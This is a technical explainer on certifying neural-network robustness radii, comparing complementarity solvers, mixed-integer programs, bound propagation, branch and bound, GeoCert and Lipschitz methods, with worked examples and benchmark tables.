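Each extra on/off variable can double the number of cases, so Chehade and colleagues avoid most of these variables in their faster solver. They split each neuron's sum into a positive part p and a negative part q:

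z = p − q, ẑ = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq ≤ 0.

Since neither part can be negative, the last condition requires at least one of them to be zero. If z = 0.7, then p = 0.7 and q = 0. If z = −0.4, then p = 0 and q = 0.4. Conditions like this are called complementarity constraints, and they reproduce ReLU exactly without whole-number variables.

An exact continuous restatement of the problem doesn't make the nearest point any easier to identify, because it has the same solutions as the original. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) explains that the continuous version scales much better, but standard solvers guarantee only a local optimum, meaning a solution that no small change can improve. Chehade and colleagues write that their formulation reduces an NP-hard problem to one that scales polynomially with the number of neurons. That can be true of finding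 a local optimum, but finding the nearest adversarial point is still NP-hard.

Standard solvers also have trouble with the condition pq ≤ 0, because it leaves them no room to move between the two states. Chehade and colleagues therefore relax it to pq ≤ ε, with ε = 0.00001, a step called regularisation. The relaxation introduces a small error, because a neuron with z = 0 can now have p = q = √ε, or about 0.003, although its true output is 0. We can run the network on a point found this way to check that it is adversarial.

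Regularisation can also lead the solver to a false answer. Kazi, Thombre and Biegler, in *Globally Convergent Method for Optimal Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, show this with a problem that has only two variables:

minimise (x − 1)² + (y − 1)², where x and y are not negative and at least one is zero.

The best solutions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the objective is 1. But the regularised problem has a solution at (√ε, √ε), which approaches (0, 0) as ε shrinks. At (0, 0) the objective is 2, and increasing either variable alone would improve it. Both variables are zero at this false solution, so the solver has not selected which one should be positive.

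Kazi and colleagues deal with this by using whole-number variables only for the undecided pairs. In their example, this step moves the solution away from (0, 0), and the method reaches (1, 0). Chehade and colleagues adapt the idea to neural networks in three steps:

1. They solve the regularised problem to get a candidate for the nearest adversarial point.
2. They sort the neurons into those that are on (p > 0 and q = 0), those that are off (p = 0 and q > 0) and those that are undecided (both zero).
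3. They fix the neurons that are on or off and solve a reduced MIP, with on/off variables only for the undecided ones.

The third step is fast if few neurons are undecided. In a closely related problem, *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) usually found fewer than 5 undecided neurons per case, and never more than 10, across 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

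### When the fixed states are wrong

The reduced MIP finds the nearest adversarial point among inputs that put the neurons in their fixed states. A closer adversarial point may exist where some neurons have different states. The distance found is therefore only an upper bound on the safe radius unless we can rule out the other combinations of states.

This can go wrong in the reversed example with the centre (2.2, 2). Suppose the continuous solver stops at (1, 2), at distance 1.2. No adversarial point near (1, 2) is closer to the centre, because points there are adversarial only if x₁ ≤ 1. The first neuron's sum is 1 and the second's is −1, so neither neuron is undecided. The reduced MIP therefore has no on/off variables left and returns 1.2 again. But the true radius is 1, and the ball of radius 1.2 contains adversarial points such as (2.2, 0.9).

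The methods behind the solver were not designed to prevent this error. Kazi and colleagues claim "global convergence to the local optimal solution", which means that their method should reach a local optimum from any starting point, but not necessarily the best one overall. A later version, in *On Optimal Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems using Complementarity Constraints* (Kazi, Wang and Biegler, 2025), looks for a point that no small step can improve to first order, and (1, 2) is already such a point. *A Globally Convergent Method for Computing B-stationary Points of Mathematical Programs* (2025) states that the simplified problem solves the original "given the correct partition", which here means the correct choice of which neurons are on and off.

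Chehade and colleagues acknowledge this by making their safety guarantee conditional on the fixed neurons keeping their states throughout the ball. If the neurons do, any adversarial point inside the ball would match the fixed states, so the reduced MIP would have found it and returned a smaller radius.

The original small network satisfies the condition at (0.5, 0.5). At the nearest adversarial point, (1, 1), the first neuron is on and the second is undecided, because its sum is 0. The first neuron stays on throughout the open square between 0 and 1, and the reduced MIP allows both states of the second, so this certifies the radius of 0.5. The reversed example violates the condition even at its centre, because the second neuron is on there, with a sum of 0.2, but the solver fixed it as off.

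We can test the condition by using bound propagation to check that no fixed neuron's sum can reach zero inside the ball, but large balls will often fail. For two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, Tjeng and colleagues could not rule out a change of state within an l∞ radius of 0.1 for an average of 121 neurons in one network and 546 in the other. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 cases, the neurons that might switch typically outnumbered the undecided ones by more than 25 to 1. Fixing every neuron except the undecided ones therefore assumes much more than the bounds can prove.

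*E-Globe*, which shares several authors with *LEVIS*, treats the complementarity solver more cautiously. It uses the solver in the ordinary worst-case check, to look for the lowest margin on a given ball. Li and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions and with no undecided neurons, the solver's result is optimal for the fixed neuron states. For the whole ball, they treat this result only as an upper bound on the lowest margin. They get the lower bound from β-CROWN, which propagates bounds through the network and splits the problem into cases by neuron state.

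### Checking the ball with a complete verifier

A complete verifier can check the fast solver's radius without relying on the fixed states. We take S to be a ball slightly smaller than the proposed one and run the usual worst-case check. If the verifier returns "safe", the smaller ball is certified. If it returns "unsafe", it also gives an adversarial point inside S. This point is closer to the center than the solver's candidate, so its distance from the center is a new upper bound on the radius.

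In the reversed example, we would test a radius of 1.19 instead of 1.2. The verifier might return (2.2, 0.9), which lowers the upper bound to 1.1. We could then test a radius halfway between the largest radius proved safe and the distance to the closest adversarial point found, and repeat. Carlini and colleagues search this way until the two values differ by less than 0.001. Starting from an upper bound of 1.2 and a lower bound of 0, this takes at most 11 checks.

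A good candidate from the fast solver can make most of these checks unnecessary. If the true radius is 1 and the solver returns 1, one check at 0.99 certifies almost the whole ball. That check can still be slow. Li and colleagues describe one CIFAR-10 case that took a MIP solver more than 2,000 seconds. Their fast solver came close to the lowest margin in the early rounds, and most of the later progress came from raising the lower bound.

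### What the faster solver saves

Chehade and colleagues compared their solver with a full MIP that already used good bounds on the neurons:

| Data | Full MIP | Faster solver | Speed-up | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.48 s | 1.34 s | 7.82× | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.47 s | 5.96 s | 2.93× | 0.0009 |

The measured speed-ups match neither the paper's abstract (up to 6 times) nor the abstract in Chehade and colleagues' conference listing (up to 17 times).

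The gaps are small, but the balls are still not certified. Measuring a gap requires solving the full problem, which makes the faster solver unnecessary. The same gap also matters more when the radius is small. For an MNIST image of a 7, Chehade and colleagues report an adversarial point at a distance of 0.1. If the gap of 0.004 is an absolute difference in distance, it would be 4% of that radius. A ball with the overestimated radius would then contain adversarial points near its surface.

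The times also cover different amounts of work. The full MIP proves its answer to within the solver's tolerance, but the faster solver proves its answer only if the fixed states are right. The faster method would remain faster only if a separate proof of its answer took less than about 9 seconds on MNIST, or 11.5 seconds on CIFAR-10.

These networks are also small. The paper's count of 894 neurons matches the MNIST network if we include its 784 inputs and 10 outputs. The other 100 neurons are ReLUs in two hidden layers of 50.

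The saving may be larger on bigger networks. Li and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 512 ReLUs and found that the full MIP was typically about 100 times slower than the complementarity solver when the MIP needed more than about 120 on/off variables. Many MIP runs reached the 2,500-second limit, while the complementarity solver took at most 30 seconds in cases with up to about 180 variables. These times are for finding a low margin on a given ball, again without proving that it is the lowest.

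### Choosing the distance

The MIP is almost the same for all three distances. For l∞, one extra variable limits the change in every input, as t does for the small network. For l1, each input has its own extra variable, and the program minimises the sum of these variables. For l2, the objective is quadratic, so the solver must support quadratic objectives. Tjeng and colleagues point out that none of the three distances needs more on/off variables.

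The choice of distance can matter more for other tools. Carlini and colleagues had to add a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to handle l1 distance in Reluplex. On the same network, only 6 of the 90 l1 searches finished, compared with 38 for l∞. The nearest adversarial points under l1 also tend to change only a few pixels, unlike those under l∞.

The choice of distance also affects how much space the ball covers. At (0.5, 0.5) in the original small network, the nearest adversarial point is (1, 1) for all three distances. At (0.5, 2), it is (1, 2), directly to the right. The table shows each ball's radius and its area inside D.

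| Distance | Radius at (0.5, 0.5) | Area | Radius at (0.5, 2) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| l2 | 0.707 | 1.29 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| l1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At (0.5, 0.5), the l1 diamond covers the most area and the l∞ square the least, but at (0.5, 2) the order reverses. The order depends on the direction of the nearest adversarial point. If both inputs must change to reach it, the l1 radius is greater than the l∞ radius, because l1 distance is the sum of the two changes and l∞ distance is only the larger one. If only one input must change, the three radii are equal and the square covers the most area.

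The same effect appears in the power-grid network from *LEVIS*. Chehade and colleagues compared their radii with lower bounds based on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. The volumes in the last column follow from their radii.

| Distance | Lipschitz bound (MW) | Radius from *LEVIS* (MW) | Shape | Volume (MW³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 4.52 | 16.24 | cube | about 34,000 |
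| l2 | 12.88 | 28.12 | sphere | about 93,000 |
| l1 | 4.80 | 47.28 | octahedron | about 141,000 |

The *LEVIS* radii are 2.2 to 9.9 times the Lipschitz bounds. The octahedron (the l1 ball) has about four times the volume of the cube (the l∞ ball), but Chehade and colleagues describe the l∞ ball as the largest of the three shapes they plot. The plot may show a different network, since they trained five to compare the radii.

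If the three radii belong to the same network, they also suggest where its nearest adversarial point lies. With three inputs, the l2 radius can be at most √3 times the l∞ radius, or 28.13 MW, and the reported value is 28.12 MW. It can be this close to the maximum only if the nearest point changes all three loads by almost the same amount. This would make sense if the network breaks a generator limit mainly when total demand moves too far from its usual level.

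In that case, the sphere contains all of the cube except the tips of its corners, so the cube certifies almost nothing that the sphere doesn't. The octahedron reaches further along each axis. Unlike the cube and the sphere, it includes a demand pattern in which one load rises by 40 MW and the others stay the same.

Chehade and colleagues nevertheless choose l∞ because cubes leave smaller gaps when several cover a region. A cube also gives each load a range that doesn't depend on the other loads.

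## How is a verified ball grown from the inside?

Some methods start with a small ball around the centre that is known to be safe and enlarge it as the proof advances, so we can stop them at any time and keep a valid ball. By contrast, a solver looking for the nearest adversarial point can find a good candidate early and still have proved only a radius of 0.

The small network f = 1 − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how large a ball each method verifies. The centre is now c = (2, 0.5), where the margin is 0.5. The nearest adversarial point is (2, 1), so the l∞ robust radius is 0.5. Distances in this section are l∞ unless stated otherwise.

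### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

The fastest method needs only the margin at the centre and a limit on how quickly the margin can change. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of f if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

Moving a distance r from c can therefore lower the margin by at most Lr. The margin stays positive as long as Lr is less than f(c), so f(c)/L is a verified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this certificate takes a single run of the network once L is known. In their version for classifiers, L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores instead of the margin. In the l∞ norm, the winning score can then fall by up to Lr while a rival score rises by up to Lr, so the verified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by 2L. In the l2 norm, the divisor is √2 L.

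The simplest way to get L is to multiply the layers' constants. For l∞, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. In the small network's first layer, the second neuron's weights of 1 and −1 give a constant of 2. The output's weights of −1 and 1 also give 2. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so its constant is 1. The product is 4, so the verified radius is 0.5/4 = 0.125, a quarter of the true radius.

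The product is too large because it combines the worst cases of all the layers, which cannot occur together here. The second neuron's sum changes fastest when we raise x₁ and lower x₂. But this also raises the first neuron's output, which enters the margin with the opposite sign and cancels half of the change. The margin of this network never changes faster than the l∞ distance, so L = 1 is also valid and gives the exact radius of 0.5.

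The margin at any safe point of D equals its l∞ distance from the nearest adversarial point. Trained networks rarely have this property, but Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed so that the score matches the straight-line distance to the decision boundary, which makes the certificate as large as possible.

In a deep network the overestimates multiply, so the product soon becomes useless. Tighter constants exist but can still be far too loose, as they were on Chehade and colleagues' power-grid network.

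### Binary search over the radius

The binary search over radii that checked the fast solver's candidate works with any sound verifier, even an incomplete one. If the verifier cannot prove a ball safe, that ball's radius becomes the new upper end of the search range. The result therefore depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are.

Interval bounds are the weakest. In the ball of radius r around c, x₁ is at most 2 + r and x₁ − x₂ is at least 1.5 − 2r, so intervals give

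f ≥ 1 − (2 + r) + (1.5 − 2r) = 0.5 − 3r.

This is positive only if r is below 1/6. A binary search for r between 0 and 1 fails at 0.5 and 0.25, succeeds at 0.125, fails at 0.1875, succeeds at 0.15625, and converges to 1/6.

Linear bound propagation writes the bounds on each neuron as formulas in the inputs instead of fixed numbers, so terms from different neurons can cancel. The second neuron's sum is at least 1.5 − 2r, so the neuron stays on for every r below 0.75 and its output is exactly x₁ − x₂. Substituting this into the margin gives

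f = 1 − x₁ + (x₁ − x₂) = 1 − x₂ ≥ 0.5 − r.

The x₁ terms cancel, and the search now reaches the true radius of 0.5.

If a neuron can switch within the ball, a single formula no longer describes its output. Suppose its sum z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Linear bound propagation then encloses the neuron between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1, and some verifiers search for the value that gives the best bound, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*.

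The space between the two lines can make the search stop before it reaches the true radius. The reversed example has the margin g = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1, and its true radius at (2.2, 2) is 1. For any r above 0.1, the second neuron can switch, and the upper line gives g ≥ 1.1 − 2r. This bound reaches zero at r = 0.55, so the search settles there.

At r = 0.6, for example, the bound is −0.1 although the true minimum of g is 0.4. The bound comes from the corner (1.6, 1.4), where the upper line allows an output of 0.7 but the real neuron outputs 0.2. The verifier returns "unknown", so the search must treat this radius as a failure and try a smaller one.

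The final radius is still valid, because every ball that the verifier accepted is safe. But we can't infer where the adversarial points are from the smallest radius at which an incomplete verifier failed. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) therefore distinguishes the "approximate" radius that such a search finds from the "exact" radius that a complete verifier gives. Even the exact radius is correct only to within the search's stopping tolerance.

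If the radius must be a whole number, the search can find the exact maximum and needs no tolerance. *QVIP* (2022) uses this for quantised networks, which compute with low-precision numbers. It starts at radius 1 and increases the radius by a fixed step until a check fails, then repeatedly halves the last step to find the maximum.

### Splitting the ball into cases

Branch and bound turns an incomplete verifier into a complete one. If the bound for a ball is not positive, the verifier picks a neuron that can switch within the ball and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It computes a new bound for each and splits again any subproblem whose bound is still not positive. The ball is safe once every subproblem has a positive bound. If any subproblem yields a real adversarial point, the ball is unsafe and the search stops.

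One split is enough for the reversed example. At r = 0.9, the bound for the whole ball is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. With the second neuron on, g = x₂ − 1, which is at least 0.1 in the ball. With it off, g = x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.3. g is positive in both cases, so the ball is safe. The same argument works for every radius below 1.

| Method | Radius at (2, 0.5), original f | Radius at (2.2, 2), reversed g |
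|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Interval bounds | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Linear bounds with splitting | 0.5 | 1 |
| True radius | 0.5 | 1 |

Each split also adds a constraint on the inputs. For example, if the second neuron is off, x₁ cannot be greater than x₂. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that ordinary bound propagation cannot use these constraints because it bounds each neuron independently. β-CROWN adds the constraint to the bound with a weight β, then adjusts β to make the bound as tight as possible. Bound propagation can also process many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor.

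The number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the number of neurons that can switch, so researchers have recently tried to visit fewer of them. Ren and colleagues observed that the bound usually rises with each split along a branch, so their method fixes several neurons at once. If the bound has become positive, the method searches backwards for the first split at which it did. On 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, this cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%. The bounds rose in this way along more than 97% of the branches in four of the five test networks, but along only 72% in the fifth.

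A search for a radius also wastes effort because each check normally starts from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses results from earlier checks. Whenever the verifier proves that a combination of neuron states allows no adversarial point in the ball, it records that combination. The record remains valid for any smaller ball, because a smaller ball contains no new points.

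In the reversed example, suppose we first test a radius of 1.1. The ball is unsafe, but with the second neuron off, g is at least 0.1, so that case contains no adversarial point. When we test smaller radii, we only need to check the case with the second neuron on. Binary search suits this method because every later radius is smaller than every radius that has failed. Records from a successful check can't be reused for larger balls. Elsaleh and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 1.9 times across three tasks, including finding the radius.

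### Crossing linear regions in order of distance

The verifiers above split a ball by neuron state, regardless of where the resulting pieces lie. GeoCert, an algorithm that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead starts in the linear region that contains the centre and moves into neighbouring regions, always crossing the nearest unexplored facet first. A facet is a flat side of a region, such as an edge of a polygon.

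This works because the linear regions of a ReLU network form a polyhedral complex, which means that any two regions that touch share a whole face. Jordan and colleagues prove this. Each flat piece of the outer boundary is therefore a facet of one of the regions, so there are never more pieces than facets. For an arbitrary collection of overlapping polytopes, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Except in rare cases, crossing a facet between two regions switches exactly one neuron on or off.

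GeoCert keeps a queue of facets, sorted by their distance from the centre. From (0.6, 0.5) in the original small network, it proceeds as follows:

1. The centre lies in the region x₁ > x₂, where f = 1 − x₂. The diagonal x₁ = x₂ is 0.05 away, and the nearest point of the decision boundary in this region is 0.5 away. Both facets enter the queue, and the ball of radius 0.05 is already safe.
2. The diagonal is the nearest facet and the network is safe on its other side, so GeoCert crosses it. In the new region f = 1 − x₁, and the decision boundary is again 0.5 away.
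3. The nearest facet left in the queue belongs to the decision boundary. GeoCert stops and returns 0.5.

The first decision boundary that GeoCert takes from the queue is the nearest one. Distance from the centre grows along the straight line to the nearest adversarial point, so every facet the line crosses on the way is closer to the centre than that point. GeoCert therefore crosses all of these facets before it takes any more distant decision boundary from the queue. At every stage, the smallest distance in the queue is a verified radius.

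Computing the distance to each facet requires solving a small optimisation problem, which is linear for l∞ and quadratic for l2. These problems are easy, but there can be very many of them because GeoCert has to enter every linear region that the final ball touches. A known adversarial point helps, since GeoCert can ignore any facet further away than that point.

### Using the margin to guide the search

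Distance alone makes GeoCert explore in all directions equally, including those where the network has a large margin. Jordan and colleagues therefore offer a second way to sort the queue. For the single margin f, they give each point y the value

φ(y) = ‖c − y‖ + f(y)/L,

and each facet the smallest value of any point on it. They call φ a potential. The first term is the distance to y, and the second is the least further distance to any adversarial point. A path from the centre to an adversarial point through y is therefore at least φ(y) long. On the decision boundary f is zero, so the potential equals the distance and the answer stays exact.

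At the centre, the potential is f(c)/L, which is the Lipschitz certificate, so GeoCert can start with that radius instead of 0. With L = 4 and the centre (0.6, 0.5), it starts at 0.125. The potential of the diagonal is 0.1625 instead of 0.05, and the next value in the queue is the final radius, 0.5. With L = 1, the search would start at 0.5 and could not improve on it.

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on a network with 70 ReLUs that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. They compared it with a mixed-integer program and with Fast-Lip, a quick method that bounds the Lipschitz constant. The table gives averages over 128 images.

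| Method | l∞ radius | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | 0.136 | 0.01 s |
| GeoCert | 0.191 | 1.30 s |
| Mixed-integer program | 0.191 | 0.947 s |

Both exact methods found a radius 40% larger than Fast-Lip's, but the mixed-integer program was the faster of the two. The gap was wider on a second network with 40 ReLUs, where the mixed-integer program took 0.69 seconds and the other exact method took 4.03 seconds.

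GeoCert did better when neither exact method had time to finish. With five minutes per image and a network with three layers of 20 ReLUs, its verified radii were larger than those of both other methods in every case that Jordan and colleagues considered. They list five of these, with radii that are l2 distances:

| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
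| GeoCert | 2.251 | 1.356 | 1.620 | 2.499 | 2.402 |
| Fast-Lip | 1.782 | 1.319 | 1.501 | 1.975 | 1.871 |
| Mixed-integer program | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The comparison favours GeoCert because the mixed-integer program tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. It could not have returned 2.251 even if it could have proved that radius. A finer search might have narrowed the difference, and so might using the lower bound that a solver keeps while it minimises the distance. GeoCert's gain over Fast-Lip is clearer but uneven. For the second image, up to five minutes of computation raised the radius by less than 3%.

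### Exploring one layer at a time

GeoCert treats all linear regions alike, although the network's layers create them in stages. The first layer cuts the input space along straight lines (or flat surfaces in higher dimensions), and each later layer cuts up the pieces left by the previous one. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) uses these stages in an algorithm called LayerCert, which explores the large pieces from the first layer in order of distance and looks inside each piece only when its turn comes.

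Lim and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the basic version of LayerCert never solves more optimisation problems than GeoCert, and that each problem has no more constraints than GeoCert's. LayerCert can also discard one of its large pieces, along with everything inside it, if interval bounds show that the piece contains no decision boundary within the current search distance.

Linear bounds can narrow the search further. In the small network, f is at least 1 − x₂ everywhere in D, so all adversarial points have x₂ ≥ 1. A search from (0.6, 0.5) restricted to that part of D can start at a distance of 0.5 and skip the crossing at 0.05.

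For a network with three layers of 20 neurons, Lim and colleagues report these averages over 100 images. Any run that reached the 30-minute limit counts as 30 minutes.

| Method | Optimisation problems | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GeoCert, sorted by distance | 3,298 | 212 s |
| GeoCert with the Lipschitz potential | 1,055 | 90 s |
| LayerCert without extra bounds | 1,618 | 63 s |
| LayerCert with interval and linear bounds | 613 | 23 s |

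LayerCert without extra bounds solved more problems than GeoCert with the potential but finished sooner, probably because its problems were smaller. These networks are tiny by current standards, but with three layers of 50 neurons, every method reached the limit on at least one image.

*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, found that traveling through the linear regions works better for l2 distance, while branch and bound works better for l∞ distance.

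### What verifiers can settle now

Branch and bound has since become the leading approach. In the 2026 verification contest, Ladner and colleagues found that the best tools combined it with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks. Vibecheck came second, deciding 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

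The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
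| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude problems that simple linear bounds could already solve, so typical problems for those networks would be easier. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT answered "safe" on all 200 problems, compared with 123 for the winner. But that benchmark also excludes most problems with adversarial points, so it might not expose a tool that wrongly answers "safe".

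ACAS Xu shows progress better because its ten properties are the original ones. These problems once took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Much of this success comes from splitting, since the contest's simple entry, which does not split, proved only 54 of the 139 safe sets.

Totals from different years are harder to compare because the participants vote on which benchmarks to include. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 contest had 11 teams and 24 benchmarks.

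These results are for single checks of a fixed region, and finding a radius takes several checks. At the 100-second limit for CIFAR-100, ten checks could take almost 17 minutes for one ball. If a check runs out of time, the search has to treat it as a failure, so the search can stop early even with a complete verifier.

Verification can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to certify. For a new contest benchmark, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 checks timed out. The share was 14.3% for a wide network with a radius of 2/255, but 1.3% for a network of the same design trained and tested at 8/255. So a larger radius is not always harder to verify, because training also affects the difficulty.

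### Certificates for very large networks

For very large networks, one option is to control the Lipschitz constant during training. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product is also at most 1, however many layers there are. Each certificate then takes one run of the network. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At a radius of 1, the share of images both classified correctly and certified was up to 8% higher than with earlier Lipschitz networks. This approach requires a specially designed network, so it cannot certify an ordinary one after training.

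Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, but it certifies a new classifier built from the original. The new classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and one label wins with probability at least p > 1/2, the standard l2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. This limit, and therefore the certificate, has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance, such as 0.1%. Brau and colleagues point out that greater confidence requires more computation. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, so the original network may still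 have adversarial points inside the ball.

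## Does moving the centre give a larger ball?

Moving the centre can make the ball much larger. In the original small network, with f = 1 − min(x₁, x₂), the point (0.9, 0.9) has a robust radius of 0.1, because (1, 1) is adversarial. Moving the centre to (0.5, 0.9) increases the radius to 0.5, the largest that fits inside the L-shaped safe region C.

Finding the best centre means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Each centre c has a nearest adversarial point, and we want the c for which that point is furthest away:

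maximise, over all c, the smallest ‖x − c‖ over all adversarial x.

In this section, distances are l∞ unless stated otherwise. The edges of the domain D count as part of the boundary, so the whole ball must fit inside D.

### The largest ball in a polytope

The problem is easy if the safe region is a single polytope. The centre of the largest ball inside a polytope is its Chebyshev centre, and one linear program finds both the centre and the radius.

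Each side of a polytope corresponds to an inequality aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. If we move a distance r from c, aᵢ·x can rise by at most r‖aᵢ‖\*, where ‖aᵢ‖\* is the dual norm of aᵢ. For l∞ balls the dual norm is the sum of the absolute entries of aᵢ, for l2 balls it is the ordinary length, and for l1 balls it is the largest absolute entry. The ball therefore fits inside the polytope exactly when every side satisfies

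aᵢ·c + r‖aᵢ‖\* ≤ bᵢ.

The dual norms are constants, so these conditions are linear in c and r, and we can maximise r with a linear program. Skaf (2005) wrote a short program that does this for l2 balls, using an example with 10 dimensions and 20 inequalities from a standard textbook. If the centre is fixed, we don't need a linear program, because the radius is the smallest value of (bᵢ − aᵢ·c)/‖aᵢ‖\* over all the sides, as Jordan and colleagues show.

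An l∞ ball with centre (c₁, c₂) and radius r fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) if r ≤ c₁, r ≤ c₂ and c₁ + c₂ + 2r ≤ 3. Together these conditions give 4r ≤ 3, so the largest radius is 0.75, with the centre at (0.75, 0.75).

The polytope must be bounded, or there may be no largest ball. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) uses the same linear program to test whether a classifier can ever choose a given class. For this reason, it keeps every coordinate of the centre between −100 and 100. Those limits apply only to the centre, so the ball may extend past them. To keep the whole ball inside, we would need cᵢ + r ≤ 100 and cᵢ − r ≥ −100 for every coordinate cᵢ of the centre, where r is the radius.

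### Why a non-convex region has no such shortcut

The safe region of a ReLU network is usually a union of many polytopes, with at most one from each linear region. We could solve a linear program for each polytope, but there may be far too many of them, and the largest ball may extend across several.

This happens in the small network if we shrink D to [0, 1.2] × [0, 1.2]. In the piece where x₁ ≤ x₂, the ball must satisfy r ≤ c₁, c₂ + r ≤ 1.2 and c₁ − c₂ + 2r ≤ 0, which together give r ≤ 0.3. The other piece gives the same limit by symmetry. But the open square (0, 1) × (0, 1) is safe and has radius 0.5. It crosses the diagonal between the two pieces, so neither linear program can find it.

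Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, measured how much this restriction worsens the result for decision trees, which also divide the inputs into polytopes. They look for changes to an input that would reverse a classifier's decision, such as a higher salary for someone who was refused a loan. They search for a ball of inputs that the classifier accepts, as close as possible to the original input, rather than a single new input.

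Requiring the ball to fit inside one polytope made the search faster, and the running time didn't depend on the radius. But the balls this search found were further from the original input than the best ones, and the difference grew with the radius. These results are averages over ten inputs from a diabetes dataset.

A non-convex region also makes it harder to improve the centre step by step. In a convex region, the radius at the midpoint of two centres is at least the average of their radii, so a centre that no small move can improve is the best one. This midpoint bound fails in the L-shaped region, where the midpoint of two safe centres can be adversarial. A step-by-step search may stop at the best centre in one part of C and miss a better one elsewhere.

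### How LEVIS-α moves the centre

LEVIS-α, the first of Chehade and colleagues' two algorithms, tries to move the centre towards the middle of C. For a network with n inputs, their description amounts to these steps:

1. Start with c at a data point and find the nearest adversarial point, b₁. Its distance from c is the current radius.
2. Search from c in the opposite direction to find an adversarial point b₂ on the other side.
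3. Choose a direction at right angles and find an adversarial point on each side of c. Continue until there are n pairs.
4. Move c to the average of all 2n points.
5. Repeat until the radius changes by less than a chosen tolerance.

The points after b₁ are directional adversarial points, meaning that each is the nearest adversarial point to c along a chosen direction. Given a known adversarial point b and an angle θ, Chehade and colleagues find the new point b̂ by solving

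minimise ‖b̂ − c‖ over k > 0, with f(b̂) ≤ 0 and b̂ = c + k(d cos θ + q sin θ).

Here d is a vector of length 1 that points from b towards c. Subtracting the part parallel to d from a random vector gives q, which is at right angles to d. An angle of 0° continues from b through c to the far side, 90° goes sideways, and 180° leads back to b. Angles between these multiples of 90° are not exact because q is not rescaled to length 1, but LEVIS-α only uses 0° and 90°.

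Once the direction is fixed, only k can vary, so the search covers a single line and its result doesn't apply to points off that line. Only b₁, which comes from a search in all directions, gives a verified radius.

Let's start at (0.3, 2) in the small network. The nearest boundary point is on the left edge of D, so we search along the axes:

| Round | Centre | Radius | Boundary points |
|---|---|---|---|
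| Start | (0.3, 2) | 0.3 | (0, 2), (1, 2), (0.3, 0), (0.3, 3) |
| 1 | (0.4, 1.75) | 0.4 | (0, 1.75), (1, 1.75), (0.4, 0), (0.4, 3) |
| 2 | (0.45, 1.625) | 0.45 | (0, 1.625), (1, 1.625), (0.45, 0), (0.45, 3) |
| Limit | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | (0, 1.5), (1, 1.5), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 3) |

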